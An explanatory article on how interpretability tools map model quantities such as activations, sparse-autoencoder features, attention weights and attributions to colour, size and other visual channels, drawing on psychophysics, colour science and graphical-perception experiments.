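# Showing continuous quantities in interpretability tools with colour, size, texture and motion

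## The quantities inside a model and the ways to draw them

Interpretability research studies how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. A neural network takes in numbers, multiplies and adds them in layer after layer, and outputs other numbers. Most of today's large language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words), keep a list of numbers for each token, and update these lists layer by layer. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) counted about 40,000 numbers for one short sentence in a single layer of LLaMA2-7B, a fairly small model from Meta.

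A model contains too many numbers to read one by one, so researchers draw them. Interpretability tools shade the words of a text, lay heat maps over photographs, and join the parts of a network with lines of varying width. Each of these methods uses a visual channel, which is a property of a mark that can represent a value, such as position, length, area, lightness, saturation or speed. Which channel can work depends on whether the numbers can be negative, whether they have limits, whether most of them are zero, and whether a few are far larger than the rest.

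### Five kinds of number

The table gives the usual case for the quantities that these tools show most often. There are exceptions to several of its cells.

| Quantity | Signed? | Bounded? | Mostly zero? | A few very large? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | Yes | No | No, but mostly small | Yes, thousands of times the median |
| SAE feature activation | Usually not | Only from below, at 0 | Yes | Yes, against a background of zeros |
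| Attention weight | No | Yes, 0 to 1 | Near zero, rarely exactly zero | Yes, often on the first token |
| Attribution score | Usually | Depends on the method | Depends on the method | Often |
| Connection weight | Yes | No | No | Yes, in some layers |

An activation is the number that a unit of the network outputs for a given input. In the LLaMA2-7B layer that Sun, Chen and colleagues examined, the median activation had a magnitude of 0.2, only one in a hundred exceeded 1.1, and the largest reached 2,622. Extreme activations can be positive or negative, and over 100 test sequences the two largest in magnitude averaged about 2,557 and −1,507. They call such values massive activations, which are roughly those above 100 in magnitude and about 1,000 times the median.

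The model depends heavily on its largest activations, so it would be a mistake to leave them out of the picture as glitches. Setting four of them to zero cut the model's average accuracy on a set of standard tests from 69% to 37%, while fixing the same four at their average values left accuracy unchanged. But a reader can learn almost nothing from them about a particular sentence, because they hardly change from one sentence to the next.

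*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) found massive activations in newer models too, namely Llama 3 and Qwen3. One or two early blocks add the extreme values, the middle layers pass them along, and a late block cancels them by adding values of opposite sign. A colour scale that suits the first layer can therefore fail a few layers later. Massive activations occur at a few fixed positions in each token's list of values, and *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tied their onset to the value of one fixed channel per model. Because their positions are predictable, a tool could in principle find them and scale everything else separately.

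A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an auxiliary network that researchers train to rebuild a layer's activations from a very large stock of directions, using only a few at a time. Each direction is a feature, and people can often put a name to what it responds to. For a token with activations x, feature i has the activation

f_i(x) = max(0, w_i · x + b_i),

where w_i and b_i are numbers that the SAE has learned. The formula cuts off everything below zero and sets no upper limit. It also yields a great many zeros. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, and on average fewer than 300 features were active on a token. That is under 0.03% even for the smallest. The public Gemma Scope SAEs that Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*,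 tested have 65,000 to 1 million features, with 20 to 200 active.

An activation of zero means that the feature is off. Some SAEs, such as those in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), output zero unless a value exceeds a threshold θ, so no output falls between 0 and θ. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) mentions anecdotally that the active values often cluster around more than one level.

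"Mostly zero" and "never negative" both have exceptions. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) studies features that are active on a large share of tokens. *AbsTopK* (2025) and *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) propose SAEs whose features can go negative, on the grounds that a two-way concept such as positive versus negative sentiment otherwise splits into two features. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) found this splitting in transcoders, relatives of the SAE that imitate a layer's computation. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, each neuron corresponded to two features on average, one per sign. A picture of one of these features shows only half of an axis and doesn't indicate that there is another half.

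In principle, attention weights are the easiest of the five quantities to draw, because they always lie between 0 and 1. When a transformer processes a token, each of its attention heads (small units that move information between tokens) divides a total of 1 among that token and the ones before it, and each token's share is its attention weight. In practice, the division is very uneven. *Exploiting Sparsity for Long Context Inference* (2025) found that a small number of tokens out of 4,000 account for 75% of the attention, especially in the deeper layers. *CSAttention* (2026) likewise describes most weights as near zero in long texts.

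Much of the attention goes to a token with no content. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo et al., 2025) found that in a typical prompt Llama 405B put almost 80% of its attention on the marker that opens the text. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the other tokens would then get an average of about 0.0002 each. A language model's heads also cannot use later tokens, so half of the usual square picture of attention is exactly zero. If a tool draws these zeros in the same colour as the very small values, readers can't tell whether a head was unable to use a token or gave it little attention.

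An attribution (saliency) score measures how much one part of the input contributed to a model's output. It is usually signed, because a word or pixel can raise or lower the output. Its range depends on the method, and its meaning can too. For example, path attribution methods require the researcher to choose a reference input, and *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) examines how that choice affects the explanation. Two attribution maps with the same colours may therefore use different units, and zero may mean something different in each.

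The contribution weight shows how an attribution score can differ from the attention weight it starts from. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, defined it for token j, as seen from token i, as

c_ij = α_ij × (‖v_j‖ / ‖o_i‖) × cos(o_i, v_j).

Here α_ij is the attention weight, v_j is the list of numbers that token j passes on, and o_i is the combined output. The cosine is positive if the two lists point the same way and negative if they oppose each other. Contribution weights also sum to 1, but since some are negative, others can exceed 1. In Llama 3.1 8B, attention weights alone accounted for 45% of the variance in contribution among ordinary tokens and for 8% at the first token. The bright column at the first token in an accurate attention map can therefore mislead readers about that token's influence.

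Connection weights are the learned numbers by which a network multiplies its inputs, and they stay the same for every text. They can be positive or negative, have no fixed limits, and are rarely exactly zero unless the network has been pruned. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found a few unusually large weights in the blocks of Llama 2 7B that create and cancel massive activations. Weights are hard to draw mainly because there are so many of them. In a model with 4,000 numbers per token and an inner layer three times as wide, one matrix has 48 million entries, far more than a screen has pixels, so a tool has to select or pool them before drawing them.

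### From number to reader

A number reaches a person in three steps. The tool rescales (normalises) the number, for instance by dividing it by a maximum. It then assigns the result to a visual channel, and finally a person perceives the mark. Information can be lost or changed at any step. Templeton and colleagues found a feature that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge, and the example sentence below imitates their snippets, with made-up values for such a feature.

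| Token | We | crossed | the | Golden | Gate | Bridge | at | dawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the tool divides each activation by the largest one in the sentence. *Gate* becomes 0.4 and *Bridge* becomes 1. In a second sentence, "We crossed the old stone bridge at dawn", the feature has an activation of 0.4 on *stone* and 1 on *bridge*, and dividing by that sentence's maximum leaves these values unchanged. The two sentences therefore have the same colours, although every activation in the first is ten times as large. This loss matters because Templeton and colleagues found that features become less specific as they weaken; their bridge feature was weakly active on other San Francisco landmarks. A common maximum for both sentences would keep the difference but leave the second one almost white.

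Real activations make the problem much worse. If a screen has 256 shades of one colour and the darkest represents the largest magnitude in the LLaMA2-7B layer, 2,622, each shade covers a span of about 10, and at least 99% of the activations get the same shade as zero. The common remedy is clipping, which draws every value beyond a chosen limit as if it were at the limit. With the limit at 1.1, ordinary activations spread over all the shades, but 1.1 and 2,622 look the same. When every value is tiny, dividing by a number close to zero exaggerates differences that may mean nothing. Captum, an open-source library that computes and draws attributions, issues a warning in that case.

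Even when its arithmetic is correct, a tool can mislead readers by how it maps a quantity to a visual property. If a tool draws a circle over each token with a radius proportional to the activation, the circle for *Bridge*, whose activation is 2.5 times that of *Gate*, has 6.25 times the area. A reader who judges by area will overestimate the ratio.

Readers can misperceive a value even when the display shows it correctly. In a text heat map, which colours each token's background by its score, the pale patch behind *Gate* sits between white and the full colour of *Bridge*. Surrounding colours can change how a patch looks (simultaneous contrast), and checking the pixel values would not reveal this.

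### Colormaps and fields

A colormap assigns a colour to every value in a range. A sequential colormap runs from low to high, like the white-to-orange scale that Templeton and colleagues use for feature activations. A diverging colormap runs in two directions from a meaningful midpoint, usually zero, for instance from white towards blue for negative values and towards red for positive ones. Sequential maps suit SAE features and attention weights, which are non-negative, while diverging maps suit activations, connection weights and most attribution scores, which are signed. If signed values are shown on a sequential map, zero gets an intermediate colour that doesn't stand out. Non-negative values on a diverging map use only half of the colours.

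A diverging colour map also needs a limit at each end. LLaMA2-7B's two biggest activations average 2,557 and −1,507. If the tool scales each side to its own extreme, both values get full-strength colour and look equally large. Using the same limit on both sides keeps them comparable but leaves the darkest blues, on the negative side, unused.

The steps of a colormap need not be even. In *A Testing Environment for Continuous Colormaps*, Nardini, Chen and colleagues (2020) coloured a mathematical surface whose central troughs are more than a hundred times shallower than its full range. The troughs were visible with an uneven colormap but not with an evenly spaced one. With uneven spacing, however, equal steps in colour no longer represent equal steps in value. The paper also mentions a proposal by Thompson and colleagues to give very frequent values their own colour, outside the ramp. The proposal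 comes from scientific visualisation, but the zeros of an SAE look like an obvious case for it.

Every display so far has shown a scalar field, which has one number at each place, such as a token in a row, a pixel in a photograph or a cell in a matrix of attention weights. A vector field has a strength and a direction at each place, like a wind map. A researcher gets something close to a vector field by reducing activations to two dimensions and plotting how each token moves from one layer to the next. A direction can take any angle, so it holds much more information than a sign, which has only two values. A single colour ramp can show a vector's strength but not its direction as well, so people who draw vector fields use arrows, oriented texture or motion.

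A model's vectors have thousands of dimensions, and tools usually reduce them to scalars before drawing them. The contribution weight, for example, keeps only the component of v_j along the output, so a token whose v_j is large but orthogonal to the output scores zero.

### What a reader does with the picture

The literature that Nardini and colleagues survey separates quantitative reading of a display, where someone wants a value, from qualitative reading, where someone wants the form of the data. Pizer and Ware, whom they cite, both thought qualitative reading was more important for colour, since a table or a number shown under the mouse pointer gives exact values better.

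For interpretability tools, it helps to divide further into four tasks. The first is estimating one value, such as how active the feature is on *Gate*. The second is telling two values apart, whether *Gate* from *Bridge* or *Gate* from a token where the feature is off. The third is spotting an extreme at a glance, like *Bridge*, perhaps in a page of text instead of a line. The fourth is seeing the overall shape of a field, such as a bright diagonal in an attention matrix or a heat map that follows the outline of a dog. The example suits the first three tasks better, because eight tokens with two active values barely have a shape.

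A display can be very good for one task and useless for another. The linear scale that blanked out 99% of LLaMA2-7B's activations is excellent for spotting an extreme value. Clipping the scale at 1.1 reveals the overall pattern, but it gives the activation of 2,622 exactly the same colour as about 400 other cells, so a reader can't pick it out.

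## What psychophysics and colour science predict

To estimate a value or tell two values apart, a reader has to turn something physical, such as the length of a bar or the light from a patch of screen, into an impression of amount. Psychophysics is the branch of psychology that measures how such impressions relate to physical intensity. Its best-known laws come from experiments with simple stimuli such as lights, tones and lines, so applying them to the displays in interpretability tools is always an extrapolation.

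### Weber's law and Stevens's law

In the nineteenth century Ernst Heinrich Weber found that the smallest change people notice in a stimulus is proportional to the stimulus itself. If I is the intensity and ΔI the just-noticeable difference, then

ΔI / I = w,

where w is a constant for each kind of stimulus. Suppose that someone can just tell a line 10 pixels wide from one 11 pixels wide. Then w is 0.1, and at a width of 20 pixels the same person needs a difference of 2. If a tool draws connection weights as line widths, a given difference in weight is easier to see between two thin lines than between two thick ones. Printers seem to have allowed for this long ago. The traditional type sizes in the University of Washington's *CSE442 Perception*, a set of lecture slides on visualisation, go up by one point at a time from 6 to 12 but by twelve points at a time from 24 to 72.

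Gustav Fechner assumed that every just-noticeable step adds the same amount of sensation, and concluded that sensation grows with the logarithm of intensity. A century later S. S. Stevens simply asked people. In his method, magnitude estimation, the experimenter calls a reference light "10", and participants answer 20 for a light that seems twice as bright and 5 for one that seems half as bright. Stevens fitted the answers with a power law,

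ψ = k · I^a,

where ψ is the perceived magnitude, k depends on the units and the exponent a depends on the kind of stimulus. An exponent of 1 means that people perceive ratios correctly. With a smaller exponent large ratios look smaller than they are, and with a larger one they look exaggerated.

| Stimulus | Stevens's exponent | Perceived effect of doubling it |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a line | 1 | 2 times |
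| Area of a square | 0.7 | 1.6 times |
| Brightness of a large light in the dark | 0.33 | 1.3 times |
| Lightness of grey paper | 1.2 | 2.3 times |
| Redness of a red–grey mixture | 1.7 | 3.2 times |

In the Golden Gate example, the radius was proportional to the activation, so *Bridge* had 2.5 times the activation of *Gate* but 6.25 times the area. With an exponent of 0.7 for perceived area, its circle seems 3.6 times as big. If the area were proportional to the activation instead, the circle would seem only 1.9 times as big (2.5^0.7). To look 2.5 times as big, it would need 3.7 times the area, which a tool could achieve by raising each value to the power 1/0.7 and making the area proportional to the result. Bars need no correction, because the exponent for length is 1.

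### Why an exponent is not a constant

The correction for circles works only if 0.7 is the right exponent for the particular reader and display. Stevens's exponents varied with the conditions. For brightness, he gave 0.33 for a large light in the dark, 0.5 for a point of light, and 1 for a point that flashes briefly.

Mertens, Mertens and Lerche (2021) collect the main objections in *On the difficulty to think in ratios*. Different laboratories have reported exponents for loudness from 0.24 to 0.85. Some power curves fit the average of a group but not the individuals in it. Exponents get smaller when the experimenter uses a wider range of stimuli, and an older review attributed 30% of the variance in exponents to range alone. Exponents also depend on whether the reference lies in the middle of the range or near one end. The effect of range is awkward for interpretability, where the largest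 value can be thousands of times the median.

Mertens and colleagues added their own objection, that people are bad at the arithmetic. Answers below a reference of 10 have to fit between 0 and 10, while answers above it have no limit, and participants who think in differences instead of ratios will use the two sides inconsistently. To test this, they asked one group to judge grey rectangles by Stevens's method. Another group first chose "brighter" or "darker" and then gave the factor, always as a number above 10. The exponent was 0.44 in the first group and 0.55 in the second, where a straight line fitted better than a power curve.

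They repeated the comparison with reds that differed in saturation but hardly in lightness, which is closer to a heat map. The exponents were similar, at 1.99 with Stevens's method and 1.73 with the other, but the average ratings of the palest red differed by a factor of nearly 30. After conversion to the same scale, they were 0.14 with Stevens's method and 3.8 with the other. Exponents also varied widely between participants, with a standard deviation of about 1.0 for Stevens's method, half the exponent itself.

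A simple model in Ward, Baumann and colleagues (2015), *Achieving across-laboratory replicability in psychophysical scaling*, helps to locate the problem. A response R to a stimulus S passes through two functions,

R = C[P(S)],

where P turns the stimulus into a percept and C turns the percept into a number. A fitted exponent mixes the two. It is even possible to get a power law out of two logarithms: if people sense both light and numbers logarithmically, matching one to the other gives log R = a · log I + constant, which is Stevens's law.

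C seems to account for much of the variation. Ward and colleagues describe a technique in which observers first learn, with feedback, which numbers to give to tones of known intensity, and then use that scale to judge other stimuli. In an earlier experiment with this training, all eight participants produced brightness exponents very near 0.3, whereas the exponents of untrained people in a single loudness experiment often differ by a factor of three. A colour key might similarly help readers of a heat map by fixing which number each shade stands for, but this is a guess, because matching a patch to a key is a different task from judging a ratio.

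Practice may matter even for judging length, which has the exponent closest to 1. In *A power law study of the edge influence on the perceived filling-in brightness magnitude*, participants had to judge line lengths with an exponent of around 1 before starting the main task, and all of them needed two to four training sessions to qualify.

Stevens's exponents are therefore more useful for predicting the direction of an error than for correcting it. Readers will probably underestimate ratios of areas, but it is much less certain that raising the values to the power 1/0.7 will correct this. Researchers were still measuring exponents in 2026.

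### From screen values to perceived colour

A pixel's colour consists of three numbers, for red, green and blue, each from 0 to 1 (or a whole number from 0 to 255). Equal steps in these numbers don't look equal, partly because the numbers are not proportional to light. On a standard sRGB screen, a value c above about 0.04 produces ((c + 0.055)/1.055)^2.4 of the channel's full light, so a value of 0.5 produces only 21%.

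The three channels also contribute unequally to luminance, which is the amount of light weighted by the eye's sensitivity. If R, G and B are the amounts of light from the three channels, the luminance is

Y = 0.2126 R + 0.7152 G + 0.0722 B.

Turning off the blue in a white pixel gives yellow, and turning off the green gives magenta. The two changes are equally large in RGB, but on a scale of perceived lightness from 0 to 100, yellow is at 97 and magenta at 60 (Kovesi, 2015, *Good Colour Maps*).

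That scale is L*, which the International Commission on Illumination (CIE) defines as

L* = 116 (Y/Yn)^(1/3) − 16, for Y/Yn above 0.008856,

where Yn is the luminance of the reference white. For darker colours a straight line, L* = 903.3 (Y/Yn), replaces the cube root, which has an infinite slope at zero. The two pieces meet at L* = 8, so the exception concerns only near-blacks. The cube root resembles Stevens's 0.33 for brightness. A grey with 18% of the luminance of white has an L* of about 50, halfway up the scale.

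L* is one axis of a three-dimensional colour space, CIELAB. The other two are a*, which runs from green to red, and b*, which runs from blue to yellow:

a* = 500 [(X/Xn)^(1/3) − (Y/Yn)^(1/3)]
b* = 200 [(Y/Yn)^(1/3) − (Z/Zn)^(1/3)]

X and Z are further weighted sums of the red, green and blue light, and Xn and Zn are their values for white. Greys have a* and b* of zero, and a colour's distance from the grey axis is its chroma. The CIE's formula of 1976 for the difference between two colours is the straight-line distance between them,

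ΔE = √(ΔL*² + Δa*² + Δb*²).

One unit of ΔE should correspond to roughly one just-noticeable difference. If this held throughout the colour space, a colormap would be perceptually uniform whenever equal steps in value produced equal ΔE.

### Making a colormap uniform

A colormap is a path through colour space, with the data values spaced along it. Programmers often build one from straight lines in RGB, which Kovesi describes as causing two faults. Where neighbouring values have colours that are close together in CIELAB, the map has a flat spot, and features of the data disappear. In some commercial software, flat spots can hide a feature as large as a tenth of the data range. Where colours change abruptly, or lightness stops rising and starts to fall, readers see a false anomaly, an edge or band that isn't in the data. A typical rainbow map has flat spots in the green and red and false anomalies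 at cyan, yellow and red.

Both faults are visible in his test image, a smooth ramp from the lowest value to the highest with fine ripples added. The ripples span 10% of the data range at the top of the image and fade to nothing at the bottom. With a good map, they are equally visible across the image, and the bottom edge looks smooth. The ripples vanish where the map has a flat spot, and a false anomaly appears as a line in the smooth part.

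To repair a map, Kovesi respaces its colours:

1. Trace the path in CIELAB and take N colours along it, 256 for instance.
2. Measure the contrast between each colour and the next. For most maps he uses only the difference in L*.
3. Add up these contrasts along the map to get a cumulative curve.
4. Divide the total into equal parts, and use the curve to look up where on the path each part ends. The colours at those places form the new map.
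5. Repeat the process on the result, to remove small errors from the interpolation.

The procedure keeps to the original path and takes fewer colours from its flat parts and more from its abrupt parts. But if lightness barely changes along a long part of the path, that part shrinks to a few colours, and the hue may jump.

Step 2 is unusual because it counts only lightness. Most earlier designers used the full distance in CIELAB or a similar space. Kovesi objects that people see fine detail mainly through light and dark. Sensitivity to purely chromatic patterns starts to fall above about 3 cycles per degree of visual angle and is gone by 11 or 12, while sensitivity to patterns of light and dark peaks between 3 and 7. To demonstrate this, he spaced the colours along one path in both ways. The ripples were visible throughout the map with equal steps of L*, but with equal steps of ΔE they faded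 in the half where lightness changed slowly. He gives no measurements from viewers for this, but readers can check the images.

Diverging maps can't avoid the problem completely. On a blue–white–red map, lightness rises to white and then falls, and the sudden reversal creates a false feature at the midpoint. Smoothing the reversal removes the false feature but leaves a small flat spot. Even without smoothing, values just above and just below zero get pale reds and pale blues of similar lightness, so fine structure that crosses zero is hard to see. The ends also differ in lightness, with pure red at an L* of 53 and pure blue at 32. If a tool uses these colours for attribution scores of +1 and −1, the negative score looks much darker. Kovesi suggests a map from blue through grey to yellow, in which lightness never reverses. He also warns that many packages shift and rescale data before colouring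 them, so zero may not get the neutral colour.

### The white-to-red ramp

Text heat maps often use a ramp from white to red, in which a score s between 0 and 1 gives the RGB colour (1, 1 − s, 1 − s). At s = 0.5, green and blue each produce 21.4% of their full light, so the relative luminance Y is 0.2126 + 0.7874 × 0.214 = 0.381. The cube root of Y is 0.725, so the lightness L* is 116 × 0.725 − 16 = 68. The table shows the same calculation for five scores, with the changes between rows.

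| Score | L* | a* | b* | Change in L* | ΔE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | – | – |
| 0.25 | 83 | 23 | 9 | 17 | 30 |
| 0.5 | 68 | 48 | 23 | 15 | 33 |
| 0.75 | 57 | 71 | 45 | 11 | 33 |
| 1 | 53 | 80 | 67 | 4 | 25 |

Lightness falls by 32 in the first half of the ramp and by 15 in the second, and it hardly changes in the last quarter. The total colour difference is much more even. The straight-line distance is 62 from white to the middle of the ramp and 57 from the middle to pure red, because a* and b* keep rising after lightness levels off.

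If readers judge activation by lightness, the ramp is badly uneven. *Gate*, with 0.4 of the activation of *Bridge*, has an L* of 74, which is 56% of the way from white to red in lightness, so it looks stronger than it should. Differences among high activations are hard to see. This suits SAE features poorly, because most of the change in lightness occurs among weak activations, which tend to be less specific. If ΔE is the right measure instead, the ramp is acceptable.

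Whether the ramp is uniform depends on the size of the coloured areas, because size determines which measure applies. In fairly large patches, such as long highlighted phrases, the difference between pink and red helps a reader tell two highlights apart. Kovesi's argument for lightness is much stronger for an attention matrix with cells a few pixels wide, or a heat map over a dog's fur.

Respacing can't make the steps even in both L* and ΔE either. Equal steps in L* would put the scores 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 at saturations of about 0.17, 0.35 and 0.56. The first quarter of the scores would then cover a ΔE of 20 and the last quarter 49. A path that gets steadily darker, such as one that continues from red to dark red, would suit both measures better than any respacing of this one.

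### Small marks and small features

The experiments behind CIELAB used large, isolated patches in controlled conditions. Szafir (2017), in *Modeling Color Difference for Visualization Design*, measured how much larger colour differences must be for people to notice them in charts on ordinary screens. Online participants saw a scatterplot, bar chart or line graph with two coloured marks among mid-grey ones, and reported whether the two had the same colour. For dots 50 pixels wide, they noticed a difference half the time when it reached about 5.5 units in L*, 6.8 in a* or 8.0 in b*. For dots 6 pixels wide, the thresholds were 8.4, 16.1 and 19.5. Shrinking the dots raised the threshold for L* by about half and more than doubled the thresholds for a* and b*, which is consistent with Kovesi's argument.

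Dividing each component of ΔE by its threshold gives a rough count of the noticeable steps on the white-to-red ramp. A 50-pixel dot has 17 or 18 steps and a 6-pixel dot has about 9, so a reader comparing two separate marks cannot tell most of a screen's 256 shades of red apart.

People distinguished colours more easily on bars than on dots of the same thickness, and longer bars helped further, until they were about twice as long as they were thick. This is useful for text heat maps, because the background of a word is a short horizontal bar. Szafir's threshold for lightness on bars is

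ND_L = p / (0.1061 − 0.0107/t − 0.003/r),

where p is the proportion of differences that viewers should notice, t is the thickness in degrees (25 pixels to a degree in her conversion) and r is the length divided by the thickness. There are similar formulas for a* and b*. A word background 18 pixels high and 36 wide has t = 0.75 and r = 2, and with p = 0.5 the thresholds come to 5.5, 6.9 and 8.5. On these figures scores of 0 and 0.1 are 1.8 thresholds apart, while 0.9 and 1 are 0.9 apart, so most readers would miss the difference between the two strongest words.

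We don't know how far off these numbers are, or in which direction. Szafir's test colours had an L* between 30 and 65, so the paler half of the ramp lies outside the range she measured. She also used vertical bars and left out heat maps, because simultaneous contrast affects heat maps heavily. The formulas are probably better for comparing designs than for predicting what a given reader will notice.

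Szafir applied her thresholds to ColorBrewer, a popular collection of palettes originally designed for maps. With dots 10 pixels wide and lines 4 pixels thick, 13 of its 18 nine-step sequential palettes had neighbouring colours less than one just-noticeable difference apart. The Reds palette, which resembles the colours usually used in text heat maps, was one of the five that did not.

Features in the data may not be equally visible even when neighbouring colours are equally distinct. *Evaluating the Perceptual Uniformity of Color Sequences for Feature Discrimination* (Ware, Turton and colleagues, 2017) tested this with ripples like Kovesi's, which got fainter towards the top of the image. Participants clicked on the highest point where they could still see the ripples, at 30 places along each colormap. The study had 121 valid participants and tested seven colormaps, including a grey scale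 with equal steps of L*.

Viridis, a widely used ramp from dark purple to yellow, was the most uniform map, with only a slight loss at the dark end. The L*-uniform grey revealed fainter ripples on average, probably because it covers the widest range of lightness. A designer may therefore have to choose between uniformity and the overall ability to reveal detail.

Two double-ended maps revealed the faintest ripples over most of their length, and did so fairly evenly. One ran from blue to orange, and the other was an extended version of the common blue-to-red "cool-warm" map. They can perform well despite the reversal Kovesi warns about because a map that rises to a light centre and falls again can use the range of lightness twice, which leaves more contrast for each step in value. The drawback, which a visibility test doesn't measure, is that two very different values can have the same lightness,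 so a reader who takes darker to mean more will confuse a strong negative score with a strong positive one.

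## Experiments on reading a single mark

In the 1980s William Cleveland and Robert McGill, two statisticians at AT&T Bell Laboratories, began running experiments like Stevens's, but with graphs instead of lights, tones and lines. Their ranking of visual channels has shaped design guidelines and charting software ever since.

### The classic ranking

Cleveland and McGill (1984), in *Graphical Perception*, proposed this order, from the most accurate channel to the least:

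1. Position along a common scale
2. Position along scales that are not aligned
3. Length, direction and angle
4. Area
5. Volume and curvature
6. Shading and colour saturation

The order was a hypothesis they based on psychophysics and their own trials of different graphs. Their two experiments tested only position against length and position against angle. They ranked shading and saturation, which heat maps depend on, last without measuring either.

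In the first experiment, 51 people whose answers were usable judged 50 bar charts on paper. Each chart had two marked bars or parts of bars, and participants estimated what percentage the smaller was of the larger, by eye and without measuring. In some charts the marked parts stood on a common baseline, so people could compare positions. In others they floated at different heights inside stacked bars, which left only their lengths to compare. The second experiment, also with 51 people, compared bar charts with pie charts. The measure of error was

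log₂(|judged percent − true percent| + 1/8),

where the 1/8 keeps the logarithm finite when an answer is exactly right. It is an eighth of one percentage point, too little to matter when people miss by several points. Converted back from logarithms, typical errors were about 2.5 to 3.5 points for position and 5 to 6.5 for length. In the second experiment they were about 2 points for position and 4 for angle.

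Adding a frame that marks the maximum makes bars easier to compare, according to Cleveland and McGill's explanation of why people judge position more accurately than length. The reader can then judge the empty part of each frame as well as the filled part, and by Weber's law a small change is easier to see in a short length than in a long one. For example, bars at 90% and 95% differ by about 6% in their filled parts, but one empty part is twice as long as the other. A tool that draws activations as small bars could outline each bar up to the feature's maximum.

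*An experiment in graphical perception*, a later study by Cleveland and McGill, removed almost everything from the display except the shapes. Each of 127 people, from high-school students to technical professionals, made 210 judgments of positions, lengths, angles, slopes, circles and irregular blobs, giving each answer as a percentage of a standard shape on the same sheet. Position judgments were again the most accurate, followed by length, then angle and slope, then area. Technical training made no difference. Errors grew with the distance between a shape and the standard, mostly for circles and blobs, so readers should find it harder to compare circles over two distant words than over neighbouring ones. This study didn't test colour either.

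Heer and Bostock (2010), in *Crowdsourcing Graphical Perception*, repeated the bar-chart experiment on the paid-task website Mechanical Turk. They used the same question and error measure, with 50 people per chart, and added pie charts and circles. Participants were again most accurate with position, and were least accurate with area. They were no less accurate with angle than with length, although theory suggests that they should be. The order of the channels therefore seems to hold on people's own screens at home as well as on paper in a laboratory.

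Heer and Bostock also had people compare rectangles of different proportions, and comparisons of two squares produced the largest errors. They suggest that people compare side lengths instead of areas, which misleads them most when both shapes are square. People may therefore misjudge connection weights in tools that draw them as squares.

Other researchers have questioned how much a single ranking can tell designers. In *Rethinking the Ranks of Visual Channels*, McColeman, Yang and colleagues note that the ranking's precision estimates come from people comparing two values. They instead had viewers redraw charts of 2, 4 or 8 marks from memory, and included luminance among the channels. In *The Risks of Ranking*, Davis, Pu and colleagues object that the ranking describes an average observer, although people may differ in which charts they read well.

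### Seven channels without a chart

In *Revisiting Channel Effectiveness*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) tested seven channels, including luminance and saturation, on isolated marks to separate the effects of the channels from those of the surrounding chart. Their 105 core participants, recruited on Mechanical Turk, did four tasks: estimating a value, telling two values apart, estimating one channel while another varied, and spotting an outlier.

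For the estimates, participants saw one mark on a white canvas with a thin black border and typed its value, from 0 to 100% or from 0 to 180 degrees. Before each block, they saw the full range of the channel. The luminance scale ran from black to white, and the saturation scale from grey to pure red. Position had three versions. In the simplest, participants estimated how far along a line a dot lay. In the other two, they judged the difference between dots on two lines, whose starting points were aligned in only one of the versions.

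Lee and colleagues compared each answer P with S^α, where S is the true value and P and S both lie between 0 and 1. They did this once with α = 1 and once with the α that gave the smallest error. The last column below is the error at α = 1 minus 1/8.

| Channel | Error at α = 1 | Error at best α | Best α | Typical miss, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position, one line | 0.212 | 0.212 | 1.000 | 9 |
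| Tilt | 0.212 | 0.210 | 0.938 | 9 |
| Length | 0.236 | 0.222 | 0.759 | 11 |
| Position, two aligned lines | 0.245 | 0.245 | 1.000 | 12 |
| Curvature | 0.247 | 0.245 | 0.895 | 12 |
| Saturation | 0.279 | 0.271 | 0.589 | 15 |
| Position, two unaligned lines | 0.289 | 0.283 | 0.800 | 16 |
| Area | 0.311 | 0.215 | 0.424 | 19 |
| Luminance | 0.332 | 0.325 | 1.614 | 21 |

The second column is easy to misread. Lee and colleagues took the 1/8 from Cleveland and McGill but applied it to a scale from 0 to 1, where it equals 12.5 percentage points instead of an eighth of a point. Perfect answers would therefore score 0.125 and random ones about 0.40. An error of 0.212 corresponds to a typical miss of about 9 points, not 21. The offset also makes the channels look more alike than they are. The error for luminance is 1.6 times that for position in the second column, but 2.4 times in the last.

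Even the last column is only approximate, because averaging logarithms gives less weight to large misses and the result depends on the offset. With an offset of 1/16 instead of 1/8, the typical miss for position is 7.6 points. The order of the channels hardly changes for offsets from 1/16 to 1/2.

Tilt did much better than the classic ranking suggests and was statistically equivalent to position. Lee and colleagues think angles did badly in earlier work because the area and arc length of a pie slice change along with its angle, and people attend to the wrong feature. The centred line they used for length was harder to read than a dot on a line, which has a fixed end to measure from. Readers also lose that fixed end when a tool centres its bars instead of standing them on a baseline.

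### Why a correction rescues area but not luminance

People made large errors when judging area, but most of the error was in the same direction, and correcting with one curve removes about half of it. With an exponent of 0.424, people answer about 56% for a square that covers a quarter of the canvas. The square's sides are half as long as the canvas's, so someone reporting side length would answer 50%. The experiment can't distinguish people who did this from people who see areas as compressed.

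Luminance has a bias too. An exponent of 1.614 means that people rate a mid-grey as about 33% of the way from black to white, perhaps because the white canvas around it makes it look darker. Correcting for this bias lowers the typical error by less than a point. Most of the error is scatter. Answers for the same grey fall well above and below the curve, and rescaling the data can't bring them together. Saturation is similar.

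Lee and colleagues present 0.424 as a practical value for calibrating areas. However, they applied the correction only in their analysis, by comparing the answers people had already given with a different target. Participants never saw rescaled squares. Cleveland and McGill had advised against such rescaling in 1984, partly because exponents differ from person to person, and fitting a curve to pooled answers doesn't remove that problem.

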